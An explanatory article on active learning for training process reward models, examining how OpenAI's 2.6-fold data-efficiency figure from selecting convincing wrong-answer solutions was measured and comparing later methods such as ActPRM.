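# Active learning and the 2.6-fold data-efficiency gain in training process reward models

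## Choosing which solutions people label

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that estimates the probability that each step of a written solution is correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a PRM learns about 2.6 times as much per labelled solution when people label solutions that are convincing but wrong.

The OpenAI team first released the results in May 2023 along with PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. The 2.6-fold figure comes from an experiment with small models. The team ran it after collecting its labels with the selection rule that the experiment tested.

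### Problems, solutions and reward models

The problems come from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). Each has a worked solution and a boxed final answer, so a program can grade an attempt by comparing answers. The language models of 2021 got between 3.0% and 6.9% right, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 out of 20.

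Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. The OpenAI team worried about overfitting to the small training set, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into it and kept 500, drawn at random, for evaluation. Other researchers have since adopted those 500 as a benchmark called MATH-500.

A second language model, the generator, writes the solutions. At large scale, the generator was a version of GPT-4 that the team had fine-tuned to put each step on its own line. They did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning, because they wanted to know only how well a reward model can tell the generator's good solutions from its bad ones.

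The older kind of reward model, the outcome reward model (ORM), scores whole solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a model to predict the mark. This method needs no human labels beyond the answer key, but it also marks a solution right when bad reasoning happens to produce the right number.

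Training a PRM requires judgements on every step of a solution, and in 2022 that meant paying people to make them. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared PRMs with outcome reward models (ORMs) on grade-school problems and found similar final-answer error rates, 14.1% when a PRM picked the solution and 14.8% when an ORM did. The OpenAI team repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger base model and far more labels.

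Both groups evaluated a reward model by using it to choose among many solutions. In OpenAI's version, called best-of-N, the generator produces N solutions to each test problem and the reward model ranks them. The score is the share of problems for which the top-ranked solution has the correct final answer. The usual baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the N solutions and uses no reward model.

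Best-of-N requires one score per solution, while a PRM produces one per step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Lowering one of those steps to 0.2 reduces the product to about 0.13, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Longer solutions also score lower, even when each step is just as likely to be correct. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give about 0.36.

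### Collecting PRM800K

Active learning means using the current model's predictions to choose which examples to label. Its premise, according to IEEE's *Active learning*, is that a learner that picks its own training examples can reach a target accuracy with substantially fewer labels than one that learns from a random sample. It suits cases where raw examples are plentiful but labeling them takes a lot of work. Mathematical solutions fit this description, since a generator can write thousands overnight and a person may need minutes to check one.

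Uesato and colleagues had already limited labelling in a cruder way, by sending annotators solutions only for problems where the generator's majority vote was wrong. They collected 1,560 labelled solutions to 530 problems. Their rule selects hard problems but does not distinguish between solutions, whereas the OpenAI team ranked the individual solutions.

In a talk at OpenAI's forum, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) described how the team recruited mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job at slightly better pay. Candidates labelled 30 screening questions, and the team kept those who agreed with its reference labels at least 75% of the time. Later rounds included more solutions with reference labels so that the team could keep checking the labellers' work.

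A labeller gave each step one of three ratings:

- **Positive:** the step is correct and reasonable.
- **Negative:** the step is incorrect or unreasonable.
- **Neutral:** the step is ambiguous, for instance because it is subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion.

The neutral rating let the team wait until test time to decide how to treat ambiguous steps. The negative rating covered more than false steps. Under the labelling instructions, a good step should take no more than about thirty seconds to verify, and a step that needed pencil and paper was bad even if it turned out to be true. A PRM trained on these labels therefore learns something slightly different from mathematical correctness, although the two will mostly coincide.

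The team collected labels in two phases. In phase 1, the labeller saw several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, rated them, and chose one to continue from. If every alternative was bad, the labeller could write a better step by hand. Phase 1 produced about 5% of the labels. The team then dropped this method because the alternatives were often nearly identical and labellers were spending much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions.

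Phase 2 used complete solutions written in advance, and this is where active learning came in. It had ten rounds, which the team called generations. Each went as follows:

1. The generator writes N solutions to each problem.
2. The best PRM so far scores all of them.
3. A grading program compares the final answers with the answer key and sets aside the solutions that got it right.
4. The top K of the remaining solutions go to labellers, who rate the steps in order and stop at the first error.
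5. The team retrains the PRM on all the labels collected to date.

Lightman and colleagues call the solutions that reach step 4 "convincing wrong-answer solutions". Retraining matters because which solutions count as convincing depends on the PRM that scores them. Once the PRM has learned to detect one kind of mistake, solutions that contain it should rank lower and others should take their place.

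Labelling each solution only up to its first error kept costs down and simplified the later comparison with outcome supervision. For a correct solution, step-by-step labels and an answer key both indicate that there are no mistakes. For a wrong one, the step-by-step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

The K in step 4 can apply to each problem or to the whole dataset, and the team tried both. Suppose the wrong solutions to one problem score 0.62 and 0.41, and those to another score 0.03 and 0.01. Taking the top one per problem selects the solutions at 0.62 and 0.03 for labelling. Taking the top two overall selects those at 0.62 and 0.41, so the second problem gets no labels in that round. Selecting per problem covers more problems, while selecting overall picks the solutions with the highest PRM scores but also tends to favour short ones because of how the score is calculated.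 The team could not afford to test either choice at full scale.

According to Lightman, the team collected about a million step labels on 100,000 solutions. The training set they released has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly six solutions per problem and eleven labels per solution.

### Why a convincing wrong answer should be informative

A solution that ends in a wrong answer must contain at least one wrong step. If the PRM gives the whole solution a high score, it must have given that step a high score too, and the labeller has to find where it made this mistake. Lightman and colleagues expected to learn more from such a solution than from one with an obvious error, where a person would spend several minutes confirming what the PRM had already detected.

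A solution's score is the product of the probabilities the PRM gives to each step being correct, so it can't exceed the probability for any single step. If the solution scores s, every step in it scores at least s, including the wrong one. Training penalises the PRM by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, so the penalty on the wrong step is at least −ln(1 − s). This minimum is 0.92, a substantial correction, for a solution scoring 0.60, but only 0.01 for a solution scoring 0.01.

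The rule should also improve best-of-N results because it sends labellers the kind of solution that causes best-of-N to fail. When at least one candidate is correct, best-of-N fails only if a wrong solution outranks every correct one. The performance of Cobbe and colleagues' ORM improved up to about 400 candidate solutions per problem and then began to decline. They suggested that a wider search was turning up solutions that fooled the model. Labelling top-ranked wrong solutions directly targets this weakness, so a gain measured by best-of-N may not carry over to other uses of a PRM, such as locating errors in solutions that have not been ranked.

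The argument assumes, among other things, that the final answer is known. Lightman pointed out in his talk that step-by-step labelling does not need an answer key, which makes it attractive for proofs, but the selection rule does need one. Without an answer key, a solution that the PRM rates highly might be right, so it is no longer certain that the PRM has erred.

The grading also has to be correct, and the rule tends to select correct solutions that were marked wrong. If a flawless solution gives its answer in a form that the grading program fails to recognise, the program marks it wrong, the PRM rightly gives it a high score, and it goes to the top of the list of convincing wrong answers. Grading errors may therefore be rare among solutions in general but fairly common at the top of this list. The grading code that OpenAI released is conservative by design and sometimes rejects correct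 answers. The damage is limited, though, because a labeller who finds no error will rate every step as fine, which wastes some effort but adds no false label to the data.

A grader that checks only the final answer also misses solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A PRM can be just as wrong about these solutions, but a strict version of the selection rule never sends them to people for labeling.

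Selecting solutions this way also assumes that the PRM rates them highly, but the rule takes the highest-scoring wrong solutions available, however low their scores. If the generator seldom errs on a problem, or makes only obvious errors, the top-ranked wrong solution may be one that the PRM already scored low.

An example record that OpenAI published with the dataset illustrates this. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. The generator's solution has fifteen steps and comes from one of the late rounds of phase 2. The first two steps restate the task and propose to factor both numbers, and the labeller rated both 0 (neutral). The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller rated it −1 and stopped there. The remaining twelve steps factor 20! correctly but carry the earlier error through to an answer of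 320,000, which cannot be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger.

The PRM had scored this solution at 0.011, which means it put the chance that every step was correct at about one in ninety. By the bound above, a score that low does not show that the PRM was mistaken. The record gives only the overall score, so we cannot rule out that the PRM gave low probabilities to the wrong steps. Either way, the low score makes "convincing" an unnatural description of this solution.

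After marking the error, the labeller in this record rated four alternative versions of the third step, for seven ratings in all. The whole job took about four minutes and forty seconds. At that pace, the 75,000 solutions in the training set would have taken around 5,800 hours to label, though one record cannot establish that the pace was typical.

The rationale depends a good deal on how often surfaced solutions scored this low, which a single example cannot show. Anyone applying the rule to new data should check the distribution of scores among the selected solutions, and perhaps set a minimum score as well as a maximum number of solutions.

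### What the selection did to the labels

Only 13.2% of the solutions in the phase 2 dataset end in a correct answer, as expected from a rule that selects wrong ones. The exceptions include grading errors and some correct solutions that the team added by hand. However, 74.1% of the individual steps are correct. Labelling stops at the first error, so a wrong solution with ten correct steps before its mistake contributes ten positive labels and one negative label.

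Other researchers have found much the same balance in the whole dataset. *Athena* (2025), a study of PRMs for problems that include images, reports that 76% of the step labels are good, 12% neutral and 12% bad. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that this surplus of correct steps is a defect because it teaches PRMs to give plausible errors too much credit.

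Active selection gave the team roughly one error per solution, not a dataset full of errors. The team hoped these errors would be harder than the ones random selection would have found, but the share of negative labels in the dataset does not show whether they were. A common alternative, which *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) applies to PRMs, is to select solutions about which the model is uncertain. The OpenAI rule instead favours solutions about which the model is confident and wrong.

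### The large-scale result

The team trained a GPT-4-based PRM on PRM800K and compared it with an ORM built on the same base model. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions for each of the 500 test problems. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM was ahead at every number of solutions per problem, and its lead grew as that number increased. In OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the team took the growing lead as a sign that the PRM was much more reliable. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

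These were strong results for 2023, but the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing leading models. Vals AI has retired its *MATH 500* (2026) leaderboard, where Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with 96.4%, because scores are saturated.

The PRM and the ORM differ in too many ways for the PRM's 5.8-point lead to count as evidence for active learning. The PRM was trained on human judgements of steps, in solutions chosen mostly by the selection rule. The ORM was trained on automatic checks of final answers for 100 random samples per problem, a training set about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues say the two sets are not directly comparable. They had reason not to train the ORM on PRM800K alone, because so few solutions in that dataset are correct. They tried adding PRM800K solutions to the ORM's random samples but found no improvement.

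Isolating the effect of selection would require a second PRM trained on the same number of human-labelled solutions, drawn at random from the same generator, but nobody collected those labels. The phase 1 labels can't be used instead because they are few and come from a different labelling procedure. Lightman told his audience that the team "only got one go" at the process with GPT-4 because a million labels cost so much. He also said "We don't know if this was true" about the idea that convincing wrong answers had made each label more valuable.

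The team avoided this expense by replacing the human labellers with the finished PRM, which they called PRM_large. This let them label as many solutions as they liked for a set of much smaller models. They trained some of these models on random solutions and others on the solutions that a small ranking model, PRM_selector, rated most convincing.

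## Measuring the gain

The small models were similar in design to GPT-4, but OpenAI had pretrained them with about 200 times less compute. One of them generated the solutions for this experiment. It was much weaker than the model whose solutions people had labelled.

### The experiment, step by step

PRM_large estimates the probability that each step deserves a positive, neutral or negative rating. Lightman and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the negative rating's probability was above 20%. They chose this low threshold because PRM_large was slightly miscalibrated in favour of positive ratings. A step rated 70% positive, 5% neutral and 25% negative therefore counted as wrong. Labelling stopped at the first wrong step, as it had when people did the labelling.

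For the uniform series, the team drew between 1 and 200 random solutions per problem, labelled them with PRM_large, and trained a small PRM on each resulting dataset. They also trained ORMs on the same solutions, and the PRMs did better at every dataset size. This is a much cleaner comparison of the two kinds of reward model than the large-scale one, because only the form of the labels differed.

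The active series took more work:

1. The team trained PRM_selector on a single solution to each problem.
2. The generator wrote 1,000 solutions to each problem, and PRM_selector scored them all.
3. The team chose N of the 1,000. Four fifths were the highest-scoring solutions with a wrong final answer, and one fifth were the highest-scoring of whatever remained, right or wrong.
4. PRM_large labelled the chosen solutions, and the team trained a new small PRM on those labels.

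For example, when N is 50, each problem contributes 40 convincing wrong answers and 10 others. Lightman and colleagues wanted every chosen solution to be fairly convincing and most to contain a mistake, without biasing the dataset too heavily towards wrong answers. The remaining fifth is probably mostly correct solutions, since a PRM that works at all will tend to score those higher.

The team trained with three random seeds and ran a best-of-500 test of each finished PRM on the held-out MATH problems. They then plotted the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of problems solved against the number of labelled solutions per problem, with the latter on a logarithmic scale.

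### From two slopes to one factor

Lightman and colleagues explain how they derived the 2.6 figure in one sentence. They compared "the slopes of the line of best fit" with and without active learning, and estimated that active learning was approximately 2.6 times more data efficient. They did not report the slopes, the intercepts or a confidence interval, and they did not say whether they fitted the lines to the number of solutions or to its logarithm.

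A slope and a data efficiency factor measure different things. The factor is m/n, where n is the number of solutions per problem chosen by active learning to train a PRM, and m is the number of uniformly selected solutions per problem needed to reach the same score. On a chart, the factor is a horizontal distance between two curves, while a slope describes how steeply one curve climbs. Converting one to the other requires an assumption about the shape of the curves.

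Animal nutritionists have the same problem when they ask how much of one mineral supplement has the same effect as a given amount of another. According to *Relative Bioavailability of Trace Minerals in Production Animal Nutrition*, they can use the ratio of the two slopes if the response rises in a straight line with the dose and both lines have the same intercept. If the response is instead a straight line against the logarithm of the dose, they need a parallel-lines model, which requires the lines to have equal slopes.

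The OpenAI result could fit either model, or neither. The three cases below illustrate what a 2.6-fold gain would mean under different assumptions, and none uses the team's actual coefficients.

Suppose the two lines are parallel on a logarithmic axis. Uniform selection scores a + b·log₁₀(m), and active selection scores c points more at every dataset size, or a + c + b·log₁₀(n). The two scores are equal when m = 10^(c/b) · n, so the efficiency factor is the same at every dataset size. A factor of 2.6 requires c/b to be about 0.415, and 50 actively selected solutions per problem then match 130 uniformly selected ones. Because parallel lines have equal slopes, comparing the slopes would give a ratio of 1, so the team must have measured the gap between the lines and described the calculation loosely.

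Now suppose the lines start together at one solution per problem, still on a logarithmic axis, and the active line is 2.6 times as steep. Then n chosen solutions per problem give the same score as m uniform ones when log₁₀(m) = 2.6 · log₁₀(n), or m = n^2.6. Two chosen solutions match about six uniform ones. Ten match about 398, which is more than the 200 that the team tested. The efficiency factor, m/n, grows as n^1.6 and equals 2.6 only at about 1.8 chosen solutions per problem, so "2.6 times more data efficient" would be a poor description of such a result.

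The remaining possibility is that the axis is linear and both lines start at the same point. Uniform selection of m solutions then scores a + b·m and active selection of n solutions scores a + 2.6b·n, so the scores are equal when m = 2.6n. In this case the ratio of the slopes is the data efficiency factor, and 50 actively selected solutions again match 130 uniformly selected ones.

| Assumption | Factor | Uniform solutions that match 10 chosen | Uniform solutions that match 50 chosen |
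|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines, logarithmic axis | 2.6 throughout | 26 | 130 |
| Shared start, logarithmic axis | grows as n^1.6 | about 398 | about 26,000 |
| Shared start, linear axis | 2.6 throughout | 26 | 130 |

It is unclear from the text which of these the team used, and each fits part of the evidence badly. The linear version best matches the wording and has a natural starting point, because the two models are identical when there are no labels. But it assumes that the 150th solution to a problem helps as much as the fifth, which is hard to believe and would make a logarithmic chart an odd choice.

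A shared start on the logarithmic axis is awkward because the two datasets already differ at one solution per problem, with a random solution in one and a selected solution in the other. The chart also limits how far such lines could diverge. If its vertical axis covers about 35 points and one line is 2.6 times as steep as the uniform one, the uniform series can rise by at most 13 or 14 points between 1 and 200 solutions. Readers can check this by measuring the plotted points.

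The 2.6 factor is quoted without a dataset size, so the more natural interpretation is that the gain is the same at every dataset size. This is still a guess, because the calculation is unpublished.

Laboratories that measure the potency of medicines must rule out this ambiguity before reporting a number. *CombiStats*, software from the European medicines-quality directorate (EDQM), checks for equal slopes in parallel-line models and for equal intercepts in slope-ratio models. In a vaccine assay described in *Development of an In Vitro Test Method to Replace an Animal-Based Potency Test*, the scientists calculated a relative potency only after confirming that the curves were parallel. Their provisional margins required the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the slopes to lie between 0.67 and 1.50. Slopes with a ratio of 2.6 on a logarithmic axis would fail that test, and the laboratory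 would report no single potency.

The factor may grow in machine learning too. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Their algorithm, developed at Google DeepMind, updates the model as choices arrive and selects the pairs on which its reward model is most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched an ordinary method that used 200,000, a gain of more than 10 times.

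Asghari and colleagues also fitted a curve of the form 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each method's win rate and extended both curves to a million choices, where the projected gain is about 1,000-fold. That is a hundred times the measured gain, for fifty times as many choices. The projected figure is an extrapolation, and both figures reflect several changes to the algorithm, so neither isolates the value of choosing examples well.

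### How precise is 2.6?

Small errors in the scores can produce large errors in the factor. As an illustration, if ten times as many labels add 10 percentage points to the score in the parallel-lines case, a factor of 2.6 corresponds to a gap of about 4.1 points between active and uniform selection. If the true gap is one point smaller, the factor is about 2.1, and if it is one point larger, the factor is about 3.3.

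The test set has 500 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 2.2 points. Much of that error should cancel, because both series are tested on the same problems. Three seeds help reduce the remaining error, but the published text has no interval for the 2.6 factor. I would not read much into the difference between 2.6 and, say, 2 or 3.5.

If the factor is constant, a 2.6-fold gain means active learning saves about 62% of the labels (1 − 1/2.6). This is a typical result for the method. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviewed 164 studies of machine learning for wildlife recordings and camera-trap images, and the seven reductions measured against random sampling averaged 64%. The 50% saving in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* corresponds to a factor of 2.

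McEwen and colleagues warn that such percentages depend on both the pool of examples and the selection rule. If the pool is full of near-duplicates, a small fraction of it is enough, even when chosen at random. Two hundred random solutions to one easy problem may well repeat each other, so part of any measured gain could come from avoiding repetition.

### The largest dataset and the retrained selector

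Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM trained on the largest active dataset, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend line. Their best explanation was that 200 is a large share of the 1,000 candidates, so the chosen solutions were not diverse enough to get the full benefit of selection.

The explanation is plausible, and a limiting case supports it. Choosing all 1,000 candidates would produce the same kind of dataset as drawing 1,000 at random, so the factor must fall to 1 by that point. There may also be too few wrong answers. At N = 200, the rule requires 160 wrong solutions per problem, but 1,000 attempts yield fewer than that if the generator gets the problem right more than 84% of the time.

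According to *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023), active selection does no better than random selection when there are too many labels, and it can fail when there are too few because the model choosing the examples is still poor. A factor measured in the middle of the range may therefore not apply at either end. It would help to know whether the team included the 200-solution point in the line of best fit, since leaving it out would make the active line steeper.

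Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining PRM_selector during data collection, using all the labels gathered so far. The process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better than those trained on data chosen by a fixed selector. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for it.

The 2.6 figure comes from a selector that was trained on one solution per problem and never retrained. This is awkward because the collection of PRM800K relied on retraining between rounds. It is somewhat encouraging that such a crude selector produced a gain, and a better one might produce a larger gain, but the only attempt to test this failed.

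### What the simulation leaves out

Further limits follow from the design. They are inferences, and the team did not measure how much each one matters.

The comparison measures how efficiently a small PRM learns from PRM_large's labels, and using human labels instead could affect the two series unequally. People will probably take longer to find a convincing mistake than an obvious one, and miss it more often, whereas PRM_large needs one pass in either case. McEwen and colleagues found a similar limitation in research on wildlife monitoring, where most studies simulate the annotator with existing labels and so largely ignore annotation costs. In practice, the examples that confuse a model are often the ones that experts have to skip or mark as uncertain.

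PRM_large was also trained on actively selected data, so it may label convincing wrong answers more accurately than random solutions, which would favour the active series. The bias could also go the other way. If PRM_selector and PRM_large both miss the same kind of mistake, the selection rule will favour solutions that contain it, and PRM_large will mark every step as correct. The small PRM will then learn to accept a mistake that a human labeller might have caught. I do not see how to tell from the published results which effect is larger.

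The rule the team tested also differs from the one used to build PRM800K. The experiment made one pass instead of ten, used a weak selector, and reserved a fifth of the places for solutions that could be right or wrong. The 2.6 figure is evidence that a related rule works on small models, but it does not estimate how many labels the team saved in building PRM800K. McEwen and colleagues cite earlier findings that gains from actively selected data do not reliably carry over to a model with a different architecture, which is another reason for caution in applying the result to large models.

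The horizontal axis shows the number of labelled solutions, but a person's work depends on the number and difficulty of the steps they check. A solution that fails at step two therefore takes much less work to label than one that fails at step twelve. Convincing wrong answers may fail later, which would add work, but they also tend to be short, which would reduce it.

PRM_selector also needs labels, for one solution per problem, and it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the totals include them. If they do not, and the factor is otherwise a constant 2.6, a dataset with one chosen solution per problem actually requires two labelled solutions per problem, and the factor falls to 1.3. With 10 chosen solutions per problem it is 26/11, or about 2.4, and with 50 the difference is negligible. The extra labels therefore matter mainly for small labelling projects.

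Active selection also uses far more computation. In the same constant-factor case, 10 chosen solutions replace 26 random ones, which saves 16 labels per problem. But the generator has to write 974 more solutions and PRM_selector has to score all 1,000, so each saved label requires about 60 extra generated solutions. This is worthwhile when a person would spend several minutes on each label, but much less obviously so when the labeller is a model.

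### The case for doing it anyway

It is hard to think of a better experiment that the team could have afforded to answer its question. The largest uniform dataset supplied only one point on one curve. If the team used all 12,000 training problems, that dataset contained 2.4 million labelled solutions, 32 times as many as people had labelled for the PRM800K training set.

Using PRM_large also meant that one labeller applied the same standard to both series. Two groups of people, or one group in two different months, might have applied different standards, and the team could have mistaken that difference for an effect of selection. Many of PRM_large's errors will have affected both series, although, as above, not necessarily to the same degree.

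The test was also independent of the labeller. In the OpenAI experiment, PRM_large supplied the training labels, but the solutions that each small PRM picked were graded against the answer key. Copying PRM_large's quirks would not have improved a small PRM's score unless those quirks helped it find correct answers. Asghari and colleagues had no answer key for their varied prompts, so they used the same simulator of human preferences to provide the training choices and evaluate the final models.

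The experiment gives decent evidence that choosing convincing wrong answers works better than choosing at random under these conditions. It gives much weaker evidence about the size of the advantage, and little about how it would change with human labellers or a larger model.

### Checking a data-efficiency claim

Most of these difficulties recur wherever someone reports that a method needs so many times fewer labels. Before relying on such a factor, it is worth checking a few things:

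- **Baseline.** Random selection should draw on the same generator, with the same labeller and the same model to train. McEwen and colleagues treat repeated random runs as the minimum standard, because published results for random sampling differ by up to 13% even on the same dataset and settings.
- **Calculation.** Look for the two learning curves, the scale of the axis, the fitted coefficients and an interval. If only the curves are available, draw a horizontal line at a useful score and read off the two label counts. Repeat this at another score to see whether the factor changes.
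- **Range.** Find out which dataset sizes the researchers tested and whether the quoted factor lies inside that range. Results for small, medium and large label budgets are worth more than one average.
- **Labeller.** If a model supplied the labels, ask what data it learned from and whether it also graded the result.
- **Cost.** Convert labelled examples into hours or money, then add the labels needed to train the selector and to validate the final model, and the computation spent on candidates that nobody labelled.
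- **Match.** Compare the tested selection rule, model size and final task with the ones you intend to use.

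## Testing active against random selection

No published study appears to have rerun OpenAI's comparison between a PRM trained on convincing solutions with wrong answers and one trained on the same number of random solutions. The 2.6 figure still rests on the single experiment by Lightman and colleagues. Later researchers have tested the broader idea that a model can pick more useful training data than random selection does, but they used other selection rules. Some chose among solutions that already had labels, which reduces computation but not labelling.

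A later paper, *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), did use active learning with human experts to train a verifier that reads a summarised solution and identifies the first wrong step. The verifier checks each unlabelled solution several times, and experts label the solutions on which its verdicts agree least. For example, if five of eight checks identify step 3, two find no error and one identifies step 6, the consistency is 5/8. The project produced more than 40,000 expert annotations.

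On the team's own benchmark, the F1 for detecting whether a solution contains an error rose from 75.4 to 79.0 to 83.1 over three versions. The later versions also had more labels to learn from, so random selection might have produced a similar rise. Wu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that random sampling wastes experts' time on cases the verifier already handles well, but the rising scores do not measure how much time their selection rule saved.

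They also sent the experts a few solutions on which the verifier was consistent, in case it was overconfident. This was sensible because a rule that selects uncertain cases tends to miss confident mistakes, which OpenAI designed its rule to find.

### ActPRM: selecting by uncertainty

The most thorough comparison with random selection for PRMs is in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, which introduced a method called ActPRM. The PRM has several prediction heads, which are small output layers on top of one shared language model. Each head gives its own probability that a step is correct. Selection and training then alternate:

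1. The PRM reads a batch of unlabelled solutions, and a program computes the mean and the spread of the heads' predictions for each step.
2. The program finds the first step that the PRM predicts to be wrong and ignores everything after it.
3. If the mean is too unsure at any remaining step, or the heads disagree too much, the solution goes to the labeller. Otherwise the program discards it.
4. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, labels the solutions that remain, and the PRM trains on them.

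The two criteria detect different kinds of uncertainty. If every head gives a step a score of 0.55, the heads agree, but their shared prediction is uncertain. If half of them give 0.99 and the other half 0.75, the mean is a fairly confident 0.87, but the disagreement suggests that the training data is not enough to determine the score.

ActPRM and OpenAI's rule can make opposite choices. Suppose ActPRM counts a step as certain when its mean is above 0.95, and a three-step solution with a wrong final answer has means of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.97. The product is about 0.92, so OpenAI's rule would put this solution near the top of its list, while ActPRM would discard it if the heads agreed. The two rules can also choose the same solution. Ten steps with means of 0.90 give a product of about 0.35, which may well be the highest score among the wrong solutions to a hard problem, and ActPRM would keep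 the solution because each mean is below 0.95.

ActPRM misses confident mistakes, but it needs no answer key, so it could select among proofs, or among solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) uses the generator's uncertainty instead of the PRM's, and calculates it from the probabilities the generator gave to the tokens it wrote. The formula adds a non-negative term for every token, so long solutions will tend to look more uncertain. By contrast, OpenAI's product of step probabilities tends to favor short solutions.

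The main test of ActPRM used a pool of 100,000 solutions and ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model cannot score well by calling everything correct. ActPRM reached 0.673 with half the labels, while random selection reached 0.640 with the same number. With 62.5% of the labels, ActPRM reached 0.680. The team claims a 50% saving, meaning that half the labels were enough to match training on the whole pool.

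This result, obtained with a different labeller and test from OpenAI's, supports the general claim that selecting training data with a PRM can work better than selecting it at random. It does not replicate OpenAI's rule of selecting convincing wrong answers.

### How well does the ActPRM result hold up?

ActPRM uses two thresholds to select data, one for the uncertainty of the heads' mean prediction and one for how much the heads disagree. It compares a grid of threshold settings on ProcessBench, the same benchmark on which it reports the gain. The best setting's score is partly due to luck, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high.

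Tuning on the benchmark probably explains part of the 3.3-point gain, but not all of it. If nine equally good settings had scores that differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would beat the average by roughly 0.7 points. For luck alone to produce a 3.3-point gain, the standard deviation would have to be more than 2 points, which seems too large for settings that share the same test solutions.

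If neighbouring thresholds in the grid also do well, the method does not depend on one lucky pair of values. But a looser threshold also sends more solutions to the labeller, so two settings can differ in score because one used more labels. Every score in the grid also comes from ProcessBench, so the grid cannot show whether the chosen thresholds suit other problems. Choosing them on a separate set of labelled solutions would have avoided this.

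The random baseline is a bigger worry. The team trained one model on the whole pool and used its midway checkpoints as the results for smaller random budgets, instead of training a separate model on a random half of the pool. The data are still a random sample, since the first half of a shuffled pool is a random half. The problem is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. Many training runs lower it gradually towards zero, and models often improve considerably in the final, low-rate phase. A midway checkpoint from such a run has not been through that phase, which a model trained only on the random half would have completed.

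The active model may have been further along its learning-rate schedule than the random one when the team compared them. If its run ended at 62.5% of the labels and it kept solutions at a steady rate, it had gone through 80% of the pool by the time it had used half the labels. Under a cosine schedule, which is common, its learning rate would then have been about 10% of its peak, compared with 50% for a model halfway through the pool. The schedule could therefore account for part of the 3.3 points. A constant learning rate would rule this out, but the team did not state which schedule they used.

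A PRM trained on 256,000 selected examples outperformed one trained on 256,000 random examples. Because the two runs were the same length, they could follow the same training schedule, and neither model had to be an unfinished version of a longer run. This makes the result better evidence that selection helps than a comparison that uses an unfinished run, but it does not show how many random examples would have matched the 256,000 selected ones.

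In its largest run, ActPRM filtered 1,061,763 solutions and kept 563,030, or 53%, although the abstract says 60%. The resulting PRM scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, which the team reported as the best for a model of its size. This shows that the method works at scale, but it doesn't measure a gain in data efficiency, because QwQ-32B never labelled the other 498,733 solutions and their effect on the PRM's score is unknown.

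### Why "half the labels" and "2.6 times" do not compare

Needing half the labels is a factor of 2, and it is tempting to conclude that OpenAI's rule is somewhat better, or that the later study roughly confirmed the earlier one. Neither conclusion follows, because almost everything about the two experiments differs:

| | OpenAI's small-scale experiment | ActPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions selected | High PRM score, mostly with a wrong final answer | An unsure or disputed step |
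| Selector | A small PRM trained once | The PRM in training |
| Labeller | PRM_large | QwQ-32B |
| Test | Best-of-500 on MATH | First wrong step on ProcessBench |
| Origin of the figure | Slopes of two fitted lines | Label count at one level of performance |

The difference in tests alone can change how many labels selection saves. A PRM can do well at best-of-N while misjudging many steps in the solutions it ranks lower, and those misjudgements would lower its ProcessBench score. Extra labels can therefore improve performance on one test much more than on the other.

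### Selecting from data that already has labels

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the test matters, using problems with images. The study started from a public dataset of 565,096 solutions with about 3.2 million labelled steps. The labels are Monte Carlo estimates. A model continued each solution 16 times from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

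Most of these solutions contain no mistakes. Only 3.6% of the steps have a negative label, and fewer than 8% of the solutions mix correct and incorrect steps. The team's selection rule favours mixed solutions whose positive labels look trustworthy. It scores each solution as (p(1 − p) + 0.05) · R, where p is the share of steps labelled correct and R is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps.

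For example, a solution with four correct steps out of six and an R of 0.7 scores about 0.19. If R were 0.1, most of its "correct" steps would have been labeled correct because of one or two lucky continuations, and the score would fall to about 0.03. A solution in which every step is correct can't score above 0.05.

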